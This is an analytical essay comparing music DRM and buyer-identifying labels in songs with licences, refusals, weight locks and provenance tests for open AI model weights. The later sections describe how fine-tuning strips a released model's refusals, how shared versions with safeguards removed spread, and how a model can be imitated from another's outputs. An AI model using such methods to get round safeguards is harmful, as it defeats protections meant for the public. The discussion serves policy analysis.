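She tested this on artists who had recorded for more than one major label, such as Al Green, with albums at both EMI and Universal. Sales of only his EMI albums should have risen if customers just preferred unlocked files, but sales of his Universal albums, which iTunes still sold with DRM, should have risen too if customers were discovering him. Among albums that had sold under 100,000 copies, sales of such artists' non-EMI albums rose by about 19 per cent and sales of their EMI albums by about 33 per cent.

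This is the most persuasive part of the study, but discovery does not explain another result of the same test. Sales of these artists' non-EMI albums that had sold between 100,000 and a million copies fell by about 19 per cent, which was statistically significant. Across albums of every size, sales gains and losses on other labels cancelled out almost exactly. Some customers may have bought different albums by an artist without buying more albums overall.

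### Better sound

iTunes Plus songs had no DRM and twice the bit rate of the protected versions. Zhang's 10 per cent therefore measures the effect of the whole package, which also cost more until October 2007. The launch brought more than a dozen Paul McCartney albums to iTunes for the first time as well, and those would have added to EMI's online sales with or without DRM.

Zhang considered whether people had bought the unlocked songs because they were better products. She argued that the hits should then have gained as well, and they did not. The Al Green test also counts against this explanation, because his Universal albums on iTunes kept their old sound as well as their DRM. Better sound on an EMI album could have made a Universal album more attractive only by winning the artist new listeners.

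Zhang's results by genre are harder to interpret. Online sales of EMI's jazz and classical albums rose by 28 per cent, while sales of hip hop and R&B did not change significantly. Zhang suggested that hip-hop fans were already sharing files freely, so the end of DRM made little difference to them. But the higher bit rate would produce the same pattern if jazz and classical listeners care more about sound quality. Discovery probably accounts for some of the gain among obscure albums, but it is unknown how much of the rest came from removing DRM.

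In 2007, Apple never sold DRM-free files at both the old bit rate and the old price, so it is hard to separate the effect of removing DRM from the effects of changing the bit rate or price. The effect of releasing a model's weights would be similarly hard to measure if the developer released an improved version of the model at the same time.

### Why a pirate might start paying

Zhang accepted that piracy might have risen even more than sales. The marketing researchers Dinah Vernik, Devavrat Purohit and Preyas Desai had already used a mathematical model in *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management* (2011) to argue that removing DRM could reduce piracy. They started from the fact that pirated songs have no DRM, so the restrictions affect only people who pay.

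Their model, which Lasar (2011) described in an article on the paper, is a game with three stages. First, a record label decides in which formats to sell an album. Then a CD shop and a download shop set their prices. Finally, each customer chooses the option that leaves them best off, given the price, their preferred format, the nuisance of DRM and the drawbacks of pirating, including effort and guilt. One group of customers finds these drawbacks so great that they never pirate, while the other group might.

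A customer in the second group could switch from pirating to buying, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the album is worth $12 to her, the download costs $10, and the nuisance of DRM feels like another $1. Buying leaves her $1 better off. Pirating is free, but the effort and guilt feel like $10, so it leaves her $2 better off and she pirates. Now suppose the label removes the DRM and the price drops to $9, so buying leaves her $3 better off. Removing DRM also makes pirating easier. If the effort and guilt now feel like $9.50, pirating leaves her $2.50 better off and she buys the album. If they feel like $8, pirating leaves her $4 better off and she still pirates.

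The price drops in this example because an unlocked download competes directly with the CD, which has no DRM. A locked download is a poor substitute for a CD, so both shops can charge high prices. Once the download is unlocked, the CD shop cuts its price, the download shop has to follow, and some people who used to pirate decide to pay. Vernik and colleagues found that removing DRM could reduce piracy even if customers saw no difference between locked and unlocked files. In an earlier version of the model, from Vernik's dissertation, *Essays on Digital Distribution of Information Goods* (2009), CD shops were better off competing with pirates than with a legal download store.

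The label may not benefit from dropping DRM, even if piracy falls. "Decreased piracy doesn't guarantee increased profits," Purohit said in a Rice University press release, *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (2011). Lower prices can win back pirates but still cost the label more than the new customers bring in.

These results show what could happen under certain conditions, not what happened after 2007. Desai told the Duke Chronicle that the researchers assumed customers and companies follow their economic interests (*Lifting DRM may lead to less piracy, researchers argue*, 2011). They also assumed a market in which CDs still had a large share. They cited the video game Spore as evidence, since its strict DRM reportedly drove thousands of people to pirate it. That fits the model, but a popular game would have attracted many pirates anyway.

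Actual prices only partly fit the model. EMI's unlocked songs initially cost 30 cents more than the locked ones, which is consistent with the model because it does not always predict cheaper downloads. Apple cut the price a few weeks after Amazon opened its download store, so competition from another store probably mattered more than competition from CDs. In 2009 some songs went back up to $1.29.

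The claim that restrictions burden only paying customers also depends on pirates already having an unrestricted copy. They nearly always had one for songs, but outsiders have no such copy of a model whose weights have never left the developer's servers, so the developer's controls apply to everyone, including people with bad intentions.

### What students said they would pay

Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010), in *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right*, surveyed 816 undergraduates at a large American public university in spring 2007, as EMI was dropping DRM, and 1,312 more in autumn 2008. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much the students would pay for songs with and without DRM, and how many were "hardcore pirates", a group they defined by willingness to pay.

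The students treated DRM as a defect, like poor sound. Legal songs were worth more to them without it because they could play the songs on more devices. The researchers concluded that removing DRM would turn some hardcore pirates into paying customers. They estimated that both buyers and sellers would be better off, and that sellers could gain more by also lowering their prices.

Students were a reasonable group to ask about piracy because they pirated a lot of music. But the survey recorded what they said they would pay, which people often overstate when they don't actually have to pay. The students in the first survey were under 20 on average, and 91 per cent owned a portable player, so they had more reason than most people to dislike DRM that tied songs to certain devices.

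Zhang's sales figures are a rough check on the prediction. If large numbers of young pirates had started paying in 2007, sales of hip hop and R&B, the most heavily pirated music, should have risen. She found no significant increase there. Her estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one, but the gains she did find were mostly in music that people pirated less.

Together, the three studies give a record company fair grounds for thinking it could sell songs without DRM and not suffer for it, at least in a country where copying them remained illegal. The studies are much less useful to a model developer, because none of them measured harm to people outside the music market. Sinha and colleagues used "welfare" to mean the benefits to buyers and sellers of songs. A pirated song can cost its owners money, but it is hard to see how it could injure anyone outside that market.

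## Could a DRM-free song be traced to its buyer?

Once Apple stopped locking songs, the only part of a file known to link a pirated copy to a customer was a label containing the buyer's details. Journalists noticed the label on the day iTunes Plus opened. Fisher (2007), in *Apple hides account info in DRM-free music, too*, warned that putting one of the new songs on a file-sharing network "could come back to bite you". The risk to customers depended on what the label could prove.

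### Inside an iTunes Plus file

Apple had not encrypted the buyer's name and e-mail address, so anyone with the file could read them with a couple of commands, as EFF pointed out. iTunes also displayed them in a song's "info" pane. EFF's technologists wondered whether Apple had hidden a watermark in the music itself too, where customers would be much less likely to find it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took two separately purchased copies of "Daftendirekt", a track by Daft Punk, and decoded both into uncompressed sound. The checksums, short codes that almost always differ if the data differ, matched, so EFF concluded that there was no watermark in the sound. But one of the purchased files was almost 360 kilobytes larger than the other, which led to speculation about a new kind of tracking. MacRumors' *For Debate* (2007) describes a similar test by the technology blogger Erica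 Sadun. She bought one song through two accounts, excluded the descriptive data in each file, and found that 774 bytes out of 6.7 megabytes still differed. She concluded that Apple must be hiding a fingerprint in the audio data.

A week after its first test, EFF attributed the extra kilobytes to a second copy of the album cover in one file. The second image pushed the music further along in the file, which changed the tables that list where each part of the track is stored. The compressed audio was identical in every copy. This contradicts Sadun's conclusion, and the bytes she counted may have come from similar tables.

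Apple apparently made songs easier to trace when it removed DRM. EFF's technologists found two fields in the DRM-free songs that were not in Apple's FairPlay songs. The first, "sign", was 1,024 bits (128 bytes) long, and the second, "chtb", was 630 bytes long. Both were different for every combination of customer and track that EFF saw. EFF thought it safest to assume that Apple could identify a buyer from either field, even without the buyer's name. Apple could do so if it kept a record of what it wrote there, or if "sign" was a digital signature, as it seemed to be.

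### How a signature exposes a false name

Anyone can change plain text, and Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at EFF, predicted that somebody would write a tool to replace the buyer's name with "Steve Jobs". Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, worried more that a pirate could insert an innocent person's name. In Princeton CITP's *Apple's File Labeling*, he wrote that this would make the names almost useless for enforcement, but he revised the post after learning that Apple seemed to have guarded against it.

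Suppose Alice buys a song. Apple's server uses a secret key to compute a long number, called a signature, from her name and the track's details, and writes it into the file. A second key can check whether the signature matches the name and the track, but it can't produce new signatures. If a pirate changes "Alice" to "Carol", the check fails, and only someone with Apple's secret key could compute a signature that would pass. Copying Carol's genuine name and signature from another song would also fail if the signature covered the track as well as the name, which it probably did, since "sign" varied with both.

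Encryption hides information from anyone without the key, while a signature leaves it readable but reveals whether someone has altered it. Apple could have used both but seems to have used only the signature, so strangers could read Alice's name but could not convincingly replace it. Felten noted that Apple could publish the key for checking signatures if it wanted others to verify names. Otherwise, a record company would have to ask Apple to verify them.

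### Beside the music or inside it

Apple stored the label identifying the buyer in the song file, separately from the audio. A year earlier, Felten had explained in Princeton CITP's *Mistrust-Based DRM* that someone who knows where a mark is can tamper with it, while a secret watermark is much harder to find. A signature helps only if the label is still there to check, and a missing label would not look suspicious because songs copied from CDs never had one.

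An audio watermark consists of small changes to the sound, so it can survive when the sound leaves the original file. The software engineer Matt Montag traced odd distortions in music on Spotify to a watermark that Universal had put in its recordings. According to PS Audio's *Strange artifacts*, which quoted him, Universal's tracks on iTunes and Tidal had the same watermark, and listeners could even hear it in FM radio broadcasts, which would not have carried a name stored beside the audio. But an audible watermark also makes the recording worse. According to a reader's comment at PS Audio, Montag reported in April 2020 that most of Universal's tracks on Spotify no longer had the watermark.

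### Alice's lost iPod

Even a label that nobody could alter or remove would identify only the song's buyer, who may not be the person who shared it. Suppose Alice leaves her iPod on a bus, and Bob finds it, copies her song to his computer and uploads it to a file-sharing network. An investigator working for the record company downloads the song and sees Alice's name, and Apple confirms that the signature is genuine. The label is accurate, because Apple sold this copy to Alice, but the company now suspects the wrong person. The signature makes things worse for her by ruling out forgery, and the file contains nothing about Bob.

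If Alice had uploaded the song herself and then claimed to have lost her iPod, the file would be identical. The investigator would need other evidence, such as the internet address the upload came from, to tell which had happened. The label also wouldn't show what Bob had done with the song.

Felten thought theft was realistic because as many as 10 per cent of computers on the internet contained software that criminals could use to steal iTunes files. He saw no fair way to punish people based on a song's label. Harsh penalties would hurt victims of theft and lead prudent customers to stop buying labelled songs. If the penalties were mild, customers could upload their own songs and claim they had been stolen. His Princeton colleague J. Alex Halderman developed the point in Princeton CITP's *Amazon’s MP3 Store Wisely Forgoes Watermarks*, arguing that a record company could not increase the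 risk for people who shared songs without also increasing it for honest buyers, who would then buy less.

The sales figures show little sign of that last effect. EMI's online sales rose relative to other record companies' even though every iTunes Plus song contained its buyer's name. But many buyers can't have known this, so the figures don't show how customers would react if they were told.

### The argument over privacy

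EFF objected mainly that Apple had not told customers about the label, and that anyone who found or stole an iPod could read the owner's name and e-mail address. EFF conceded that this was no disaster, since such details are not especially sensitive. But it asked how customers would feel if Barnes & Noble secretly printed their names in invisible ink on the back flap of every book they bought.

Some commentators replied that people who put songs on file-sharing networks should expect someone to trace them. The law professor Randal Picker had already argued in *Mistrust-Based Digital Rights Management* (2006) that identity tags could deter sharing. He suggested that anyone who found a tagged song might collect a bounty, say $10, from the buyer's credit card, so customers would share songs only with people they trusted. Even Picker thought an encrypted tag would be enough. EFF agreed that encryption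 would work just as well, and added that keeping a deterrent secret made little sense. After the iTunes Plus discovery, Picker answered that readable names had the advantage of letting people other than Apple enforce the limits on sharing.

The best evidence for deterrence is an obviously biased survey. The Digital Watermarking Alliance, a trade association for companies that sell watermarks, paid for a poll of 996 people who had downloaded media legally or illegally. Half said they definitely or probably wouldn't upload files that contained a "digital serial number", and a third said the same about downloading from file-sharing services. The Los Angeles Times' *Watermarks, a friendlier DRM?* (2009) called it in effect a push poll, designed to get a particular answer. A more believable finding was that roughly 80 per cent of file-sharers uploaded songs only because their software did so by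 default. These people were easier to deter than those who uploaded on purpose.

The rival explanation was that the attached user data served as a receipt. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at JupiterResearch, told the Associated Press that it probably helped Apple approve upgrades to songs customers already owned (*User data attached to Apple iTunes songs raises concerns*). Von Lohmann told MTV News that Apple was saying much the same off the record. An anonymous executive at a major record company said the record companies did not require stores to include personal information, but AfterDawn later claimed that Apple had given in to pressure from them.

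Apple would not say why it put buyers' names in songs. *Why Is DRM-Free Music Tagged With Name and E-Mail?* (Farivar, 2007) reports that when Wired News asked about the names, an Apple spokesman suggested talking to Gartenberg and then stopped replying. EMI and the RIAA, the record companies' trade body, also declined to comment. Calling the label an anti-piracy measure is therefore a guess about Apple's intentions. The receipt explanation fits the name better, because Apple had already put names in songs when it still relied on FairPlay to restrict them. The new signature could have served either purpose, since Apple had reason to detect forged receipts as well as forged names on pirated songs. But a receipt did not have to be in the file, since the music shop eMusic kept purchase records on its own servers.

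### What other shops put in their songs

Apple's label was unusual. MTV News asked several other services about their files in June 2007. That September, an Amazon executive described his company's practice, which Daring Fireball noted in *Amazon MP3 Files Don’t Contain User-Identifying Metadata* (2007).

| Shop in 2007 | Identifying information in its songs | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
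| eMusic | None | Nothing |
| Rhapsody | A song number | The shop |
| Amazon | Amazon's name, an item number and, from some labels, a watermark | The shop |
| Napster (subscription songs) | A customer number | The customer, but only through Napster's records |
| Apple | Name, e-mail address, "sign" and "chtb" | The buyer, directly |

Halderman and his colleagues bought a few songs from Amazon through different accounts and confirmed that the copies were bit-for-bit identical. According to MediaPost's *Watermarks Could Replace DRM for Big Music* (2008), by January 2008 Sony BMG, like Universal, was using a watermark that could not identify individual buyers, while Warner and EMI used none.

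The record companies later moved towards marking individual copies. In July 2009 the RIAA published a voluntary standard for the contents of a watermark (Copyright and Technology, *RIAA Releases Watermarking Payload Specification*, 2009). The watermark would hold 108 bits, 52 of which would identify the song, its owner and the shop. The RIAA left another part undefined but thought it might one day identify individual downloads.

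Universal went further with a system called the Unique Identifier Technology Solution. Gizmodo's *Watermarks Could Rain on Cloud Music Locker Parade* reported that the company had released sample software for putting unique identifiers in music files. By late 2011, Masters (2011) had found the system's tags in songs from Amazon. Some record companies require Amazon to add identifiers to songs, according to its help page *About Record Company Required Metadata*. These may include a random number for each order or copy, the time of purchase and Amazon's digital signature. Amazon marks the affected songs on their product pages.

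Amazon's design addresses both of EFF's objections. Customers can learn about the mark before they buy, and anyone who steals the file sees a random number instead of a name. Only someone with access to Amazon's records could link the number to a customer. The number would still lead an investigator to Alice rather than Bob.

A mark that identifies the buyer can also restrict playback if software checks it before playing a song. According to Gizmodo's *An Old Form of Music DRM Is New Again*, the labels were demanding in 2010 that new online music services let customers stream only songs watermarked with their own usernames.

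### Marks and enforcement

No reported lawsuit or prosecution appears to have resulted from a mark in a song bought from a shop. Apple did help US investigators find Artem Vaulin, the alleged owner of the piracy site KickassTorrents, whom Polish police arrested in 2016. But MacRumors (2016) reported that the evidence came from Apple's records. Investigators matched the IP address used for an iTunes purchase with one used to log in to the site's Facebook page.

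The record companies had little need for identifying marks in the songs people bought. They had already sued tens of thousands of people for sharing files, and Halderman pointed out that they could sue anyone they caught sharing, with or without a watermark. Marks were more useful in advance copies, which the companies sent to a limited number of known people before release. According to CDRinfo, Universal began sending CDs with individual watermarks around 2000, along with a letter warning that it would use the watermarks to identify anyone who misused the music.

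Several labels later used such watermarks to accuse reviewers of leaking albums. In 2007 the label Ba Da Bing sent furious e-mails to a critic who writes at Techgnosis because the watermark in a leaked Beirut album pointed to him. In 2011 the label Ninja Tune publicly accused a reviewer for the German magazine Backspin. Westword's *Ninja Tune outs alleged leaking journalist* reported that the accusation was disputed and that the magazine sought legal advice. Ninja Tune stopped sending the magazine advance copies anyway. A label can withhold advance copies without proving who uploaded the file, but a shop that sells to millions of strangers has no equivalent penalty.

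In the closest thing to a criminal case, which involved films, the FBI searched the apartment of someone suspected of uploading watermarked advance copies from iTunes, according to iClarified's *iTunes Screeners Have Traceable Watermarks, FBI Raids Uploader's Apartment*. Even then, investigators got the account holder's name from an internet provider before the search. Some labels stopped watermarking advance copies. Public Knowledge reported that Andy Kotowicz, an executive at the independent label Sub Pop, said watermarks had been "utterly ineffective" and that he hoped never to use them again.

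## Do restrictions on model weights hold once the weights are released?

Jobs argued that DRM could never be secure because the seller had to hide the key on the customer's machine. An ordinary open-weight release has no key to hide. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that the file contains plain numbers, which many programs can load and run. A developer who wants to control how people use the file has to rely on licence terms, the refusals built into the model, or a new kind of lock that keeps the numbers out of the user's reach.

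### What the licences allow

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the weights as long as they keep the required notices. These licences contain no list of banned uses. Alibaba released its Qwen3.8-27B model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not accept licences that bar use in particular fields. A developer who wants to ban surveillance, for example, needs different terms.

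Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 3.2. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares it with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The licence lets users redistribute the model freely, as the definition requires, but it fails on other points, including its limit on very large companies and its list of forbidden uses.

Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph requiring very large commercial users to display the model's name. A year later, the company stopped calling its licence "modified MIT" and added a condition for businesses that host the model (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

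The Kimi K3 licence from Moonshot AI lets anyone copy, publish, sublicense and sell the model, on two conditions. A company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.

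The first threshold counts all of a company's revenue. A hosting firm that takes in $25 million a year must negotiate with Moonshot even if only $10,000 of it comes from Kimi K3, while a bank with billions in revenue can run the model for its own staff without asking. These terms protect Moonshot's sales but do very little to protect anyone else, since the licence's only limit on how people use the model is that they obey the law.

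The responsible-use licence for BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, bans surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), the main limitation of such licences is that they are not enforceable after release. Developers have also changed their minds about restricting use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion was first released with restrictions on use, then under an open-source licence, then with restrictions again. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but not those of R1.

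| Type of licence | Example | May users pass copies on? | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek R1 | Yes | None on use |
| Custom, mainly commercial | Kimi K3 | Yes | Large hosts need a separate agreement; very large products must show the name |
| Custom, with a use policy | Llama 3.2 | Yes | Very large companies need Meta's permission; list of banned uses |
| Responsible-use | BLOOM | Yes, with the same restrictions | List of banned uses |

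Moonshot has a reasonable chance of enforcing its hosting condition, because cloud platforms have to advertise the models they sell. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called the $20 million threshold "comically low" and said that almost all platforms that resell models already exceed it. These companies also have lawyers, assets and a reason to stay on good terms with Moonshot. Moonshot is less likely to find out about someone who uses the model to write fraudulent e-mails, because that person has no reason to disclose it.

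A developer can also set tighter rules for hosted access than for downloads. Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models, forbids customers from using them to build competing AI systems. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has no such ban for people who download the model and run it themselves.

### Lost terms

Many users never see a model's original licence, because they get the model as part of somebody else's software. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model and then to an application on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They grouped licences by the obligations they impose and checked whether each group carried over from one step to the next.

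Licences written for AI models, including Llama's and the responsible-use licences, survived only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. In 77.9 per cent of those steps, the application had a permissive licence instead. StarCoder, a model for writing programs, has a licence that bans certain uses, but of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's. Permissive licences, by contrast, survived the whole chain 95.1 per cent of the time. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader audit from the year before, found that applications replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 per cent of steps from model to application.

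These figures don't show that 314 developers broke StarCoder's licence, because the researchers compared labels rather than legal duties, and a label on GitHub may describe only the programmer's own code. They also studied popular models with declared training data, which most models lack. But a missing label matters even if the original terms still apply, because the next user has no warning of them. Song buyers didn't need such a warning, because copyright protected a song whether or not the file mentioned it, and most people knew that putting music on a file-sharing network was illegal.

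### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known alleged breach of a model licence involves Meta. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use of the company's models by the Chinese army "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy" (Reuters, carried by Daily Maverick, 2024). Reuters added that Meta had few ways to enforce the policy because its models were public.

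Meta also played down the case. In a statement printed in the Ghanaian Times article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a spokesperson said that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. That may be true of China's military strength, but Meta still had little means of enforcing the licence. It could not withdraw the model, and a lawsuit against researchers at a Chinese military institute would have been unlikely to stop them.

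The researchers disclosed in their own paper that ChatBIT came from Llama, so nobody needed a hidden mark to trace it. Meta still had no practical way to stop the people using the model, even though it knew who they were and where the model came from.

### Can anyone own the weights?

Even against a defendant in California, Meta would face a more basic difficulty because it may not own its weights the way a record company owns a recording. Henderson and Lemley think US copyright law probably does not protect weights.

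Copyright may not protect model weights, for two reasons. First, it protects only works created by humans, and although developers choose the training data and the method, an automatic process sets the billions of individual values. The US Copyright Office has compared a person who prompts an AI system to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist and so isn't the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer training a model is in much the same position. Second, copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

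There is a respectable argument that copyright protects model weights. US courts have long treated word-for-word copying of a compiled program as infringement, even though only a machine can read its ones and zeros. Weights are also unreadable numbers, and people copy them whole. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form.

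No court has settled whether restrictions on model weights hold after release. But copyright in weights is unlikely, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) and Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons*. In Europe, the functional nature of weights also counts against copyright, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* The article also discusses whether the EU's separate database right, which has no US equivalent, might protect weights instead.

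A licence on model weights is much harder to enforce against people who never agreed to it if copyright does not protect the weights. Suppose Dana clicks "I agree", downloads a model and posts it on another website, and Erik downloads it there without agreeing to anything. If copyright protects the weights, Erik needs the owner's permission to copy them. Only the licence gives that permission, so he must follow its conditions or infringe. Without copyright, he needs no permission. The developer still has a contract with Dana, but a contract binds only the people who made it, and Dana has not broken it if the licence allowed her to share the model.

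A license may be unenforceable even against someone who agreed to it. Some US courts refuse to enforce contracts that ban copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to hold up in court. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforced, because they restrict how someone uses the model and because judges may see good reasons to uphold them.

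Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had gone to court to enforce its terms, even though people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, almost certainly in breach of the licence. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but under public law rather than a licence. Developers may be reluctant to sue because they train their models on text collected from other companies' websites, often against those sites' terms, so a victory for strict terms could be used against them.

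Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislators to ban harmful uses directly. A statute applies to both Dana and Erik, regardless of what license terms either of them accepted. Someone would still have to find out what Erik was doing.

### Refusals that users can remove

A model's refusals are distributed with its weights, much as FairPlay was distributed with each song, but they are a much weaker protection because they do not depend on any secret. They are tendencies stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the weights can change those tendencies with further training.

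Developers can't simply block fine-tuning, because it is one of the main reasons to download a model. A hospital adapting a model to its own records and a fraudster removing a model's refusals are both fine-tuning a file they possess.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that users could change a released model's behaviour with minimal cost and effort, and that ways around safeguards were keeping pace with the safeguards. It also described evidence that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it, and that standard tests often fail to detect this. FairPlay had no equivalent weakness, since a customer could not unlock a song by accident.

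Once one person removes a model's refusals and shares the result, anyone can use the model without them. Nobel and colleagues mentioned versions of Llama that other people had published with all the original safeguards removed. One unlocked copy of a song could spread in the same way, but Apple could repair FairPlay afterwards, while a developer cannot repair copies of a model that people already have.

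US law also protected FairPlay more than it protects the safeguards in open models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts the bypassing of technology, such as encryption, that controls access to copyrighted works, so anyone who defeated FairPlay's technical barrier risked a lawsuit. The Copyright Office decided in 2024 that getting around a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, does not count as circumvention under that section. People who retrain an open model therefore face little risk under this law, and they have no comparable technical barrier to defeat.

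Refusal training still has some value after release, because many people run a model without modifying it and so leave its refusals in place. Researchers are also developing safeguards that would make retraining harder. Henderson has worked on one such method, but he accepts that an attacker with full access and unlimited resources could always defeat it. Refusals therefore discourage casual misuse, but a developer worried about determined misuse would do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model before release.

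### Locking the weights

Some researchers want to give weights a lock more like FairPlay. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang et al., 2025) describes the ideal as a model that people can run on their own computers, with its usual accuracy and speed, without holding the raw weights. This would keep users' data private while leaving the developer in control of the model. It would also make the model hard to retrain for abuse, which would help protect its refusals.

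Researchers have proposed several technical ways to enforce restrictions on released weights. A developer could publish a rewritten version of the weights that gives the same answers but is meant to hide the original numbers. It could bind the model to hardware, so that it works properly only on a chip with a particular configuration. It could also keep the weights encrypted even while the computer is using them. Cryptographic methods for calculating with encrypted numbers offer strong guarantees, but Yang and colleagues report that they need orders of magnitude more time and computing power than running a model normally, which rules them out for everyday use of large language models.

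Yang and colleagues set out what a lock would have to achieve. In their most basic definition, a release is secure against recovery if, for any attacker with realistic computing power,

Pr(the attacker produces weights that match the originals) ≤ ε

where Pr means probability and ε is a number so small that it can safely be ignored. They consider this a weak standard, because an attacker may not need the exact original weights to get what they want. When they analysed one proposed scheme for obscuring weights, they found that it was insecure.

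Jobs's objection applies fully to any lock that consists only of software, because the computer's owner can examine everything needed to open it.

A manufacturer can put the key to encrypted weights inside a chip that decrypts them internally and is designed never to reveal the key. The key is still on the user's machine, as Jobs said it must be, but the user has no obvious way to reach it. Whether a skilled person could extract it anyway depends on how well the manufacturer built the chip and how much money and equipment the attacker has, so Jobs's claim that someone would always succeed could turn out to be wrong.

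Weights are easier to protect than music in one respect. Anyone can record a song when it is played, but a model can answer users without its weights ever leaving the chip. Users can still train another model to imitate those answers, as Stanford researchers did in 2023 when they used output from an OpenAI model to turn a small Llama model into a chatbot called Alpaca. But this takes more work than recording a song, and the imitation may be much less capable.

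In other respects, the attacker has the advantage. Governments might be among those with the most to gain from extracting a leading model, and they could work on a chip in their own laboratory for as long as they liked. A single success would give them an unprotected copy that runs anywhere. The chip's maker would also have to keep its secrets, much as Apple would have had to trust every company that licensed FairPlay to keep FairPlay's.

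A developer that released its weights as a locked file that worked only on approved machines would be giving customers what iTunes customers had before iTunes Plus, not following Apple's 2007 example. This could still be a step towards openness for a company that now offers only hosted access, but a company that already publishes its weights would be introducing DRM.

### When sharing breaks no rule

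The buyer's name embedded in an iTunes Plus song was useful as evidence only because copyright still applied. If a song containing a buyer's name turned up on a file-sharing network, somebody had broken the law.

If Alibaba put a different mark in every downloaded copy of Qwen3.8-27B, it could tell which customer's copy had ended up on a stranger's website. But it would have no grounds for complaint, because the model's Apache 2.0 license allows customers to pass it on.

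The more restrictive licences do little to change this, because they also let users pass on Kimi K3, Llama 3.2 and BLOOM. People break those licences by using the model for a banned purpose, hosting it on a large scale without an agreement, or leaving off a required name. A mark that identifies the original recipient doesn't reveal any of these breaches. A fingerprint that identifies the model itself could be more useful, for example if Moonshot wanted to show that a hosting company's unnamed model was Kimi K3.

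Tracing a copy of a model to its original recipient matters only if the licence limits sharing. The closest parallel to iTunes Plus would be an unlocked model with a different mark in each copy, supplied to customers who had agreed not to share it. They could run it on any suitable computer and fine-tune it as they wished. A copy found elsewhere would be evidence that a customer had broken the agreement or failed to keep the file safe.

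Such an arrangement would avoid some of the legal problems with open licences. Every customer would have signed a contract, so the developer could bring a claim against a customer whose copy leaked without first proving that it owned a copyright in the weights. The contract could also make customers responsible for theft from their own computers, which would have been absurd for a 99-cent song but is a normal term for a business. The developer might also keep trade secret protection, which it would lose by posting the weights publicly. Chambers lists trade secrets and contracts as the practical ways to protect weights in the United States.

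The developer could also refuse to supply its next model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries using Chinese open models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. A business that wants the next model has a similar reason to protect its copy of the current one.

If model weights have no copyright, a developer would have less protection than the record companies had. The record companies could sue anyone who shared a song, including people who had never dealt with Apple. A developer may have a strong case against the customer who leaked a model, but little or no case against the thousands of strangers who download it afterwards.

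## Can released weights be traced to their source and their users?

To enforce a licence or contract, a developer first has to show that a suspect model is its own. An unmodified copy is easy to identify because its file is identical to the original. But people also fine-tune models, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and merge them with other models by averaging their weights. These changes, usually made for innocent reasons, all alter the file. A good tracing method has to work after all three, and it should almost never match an unrelated model.

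Tracing also depends on whether the developer can inspect the suspect model's weights. The developer can do so if someone publishes the model, but sees only its answers if a company runs it on its own servers.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. Fine-tuning changes the weights far less than the original training did, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble those of the model it came from. The weights of two models that started from separate random numbers are unlikely to match in detail, even if both models were trained on the same web pages.

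*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this resemblance into a statistical test. The tester assumes two models started from separate random weights and calculates how unlikely their similarity would be. For comparison, the tester makes altered copies of the existing models, because training new ones would cost too much. If the assumption is right, training was just as likely to produce these copies as the originals. One way to make such a copy is to renumber a model's internal units, which have no natural order, without changing what the model does.

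Suppose the tester makes 999 copies and the original pair is more alike than any of them. If the models were unrelated, this would happen by chance once in 1,000 times. The tester sets the false-alarm rate by deciding in advance how unlikely a result must be to count as a match.

The researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and it identified every related pair. It still worked when one of the models had been fine-tuned for a long time. They also built a version that compares the models' internal activity rather than directly matching their weights. This version works despite changes to a model's structure and deliberate disguise, and it can identify which parts of a model came from another. It doesn't give exact probabilities, though in experiments its results behaved as if they were exact.

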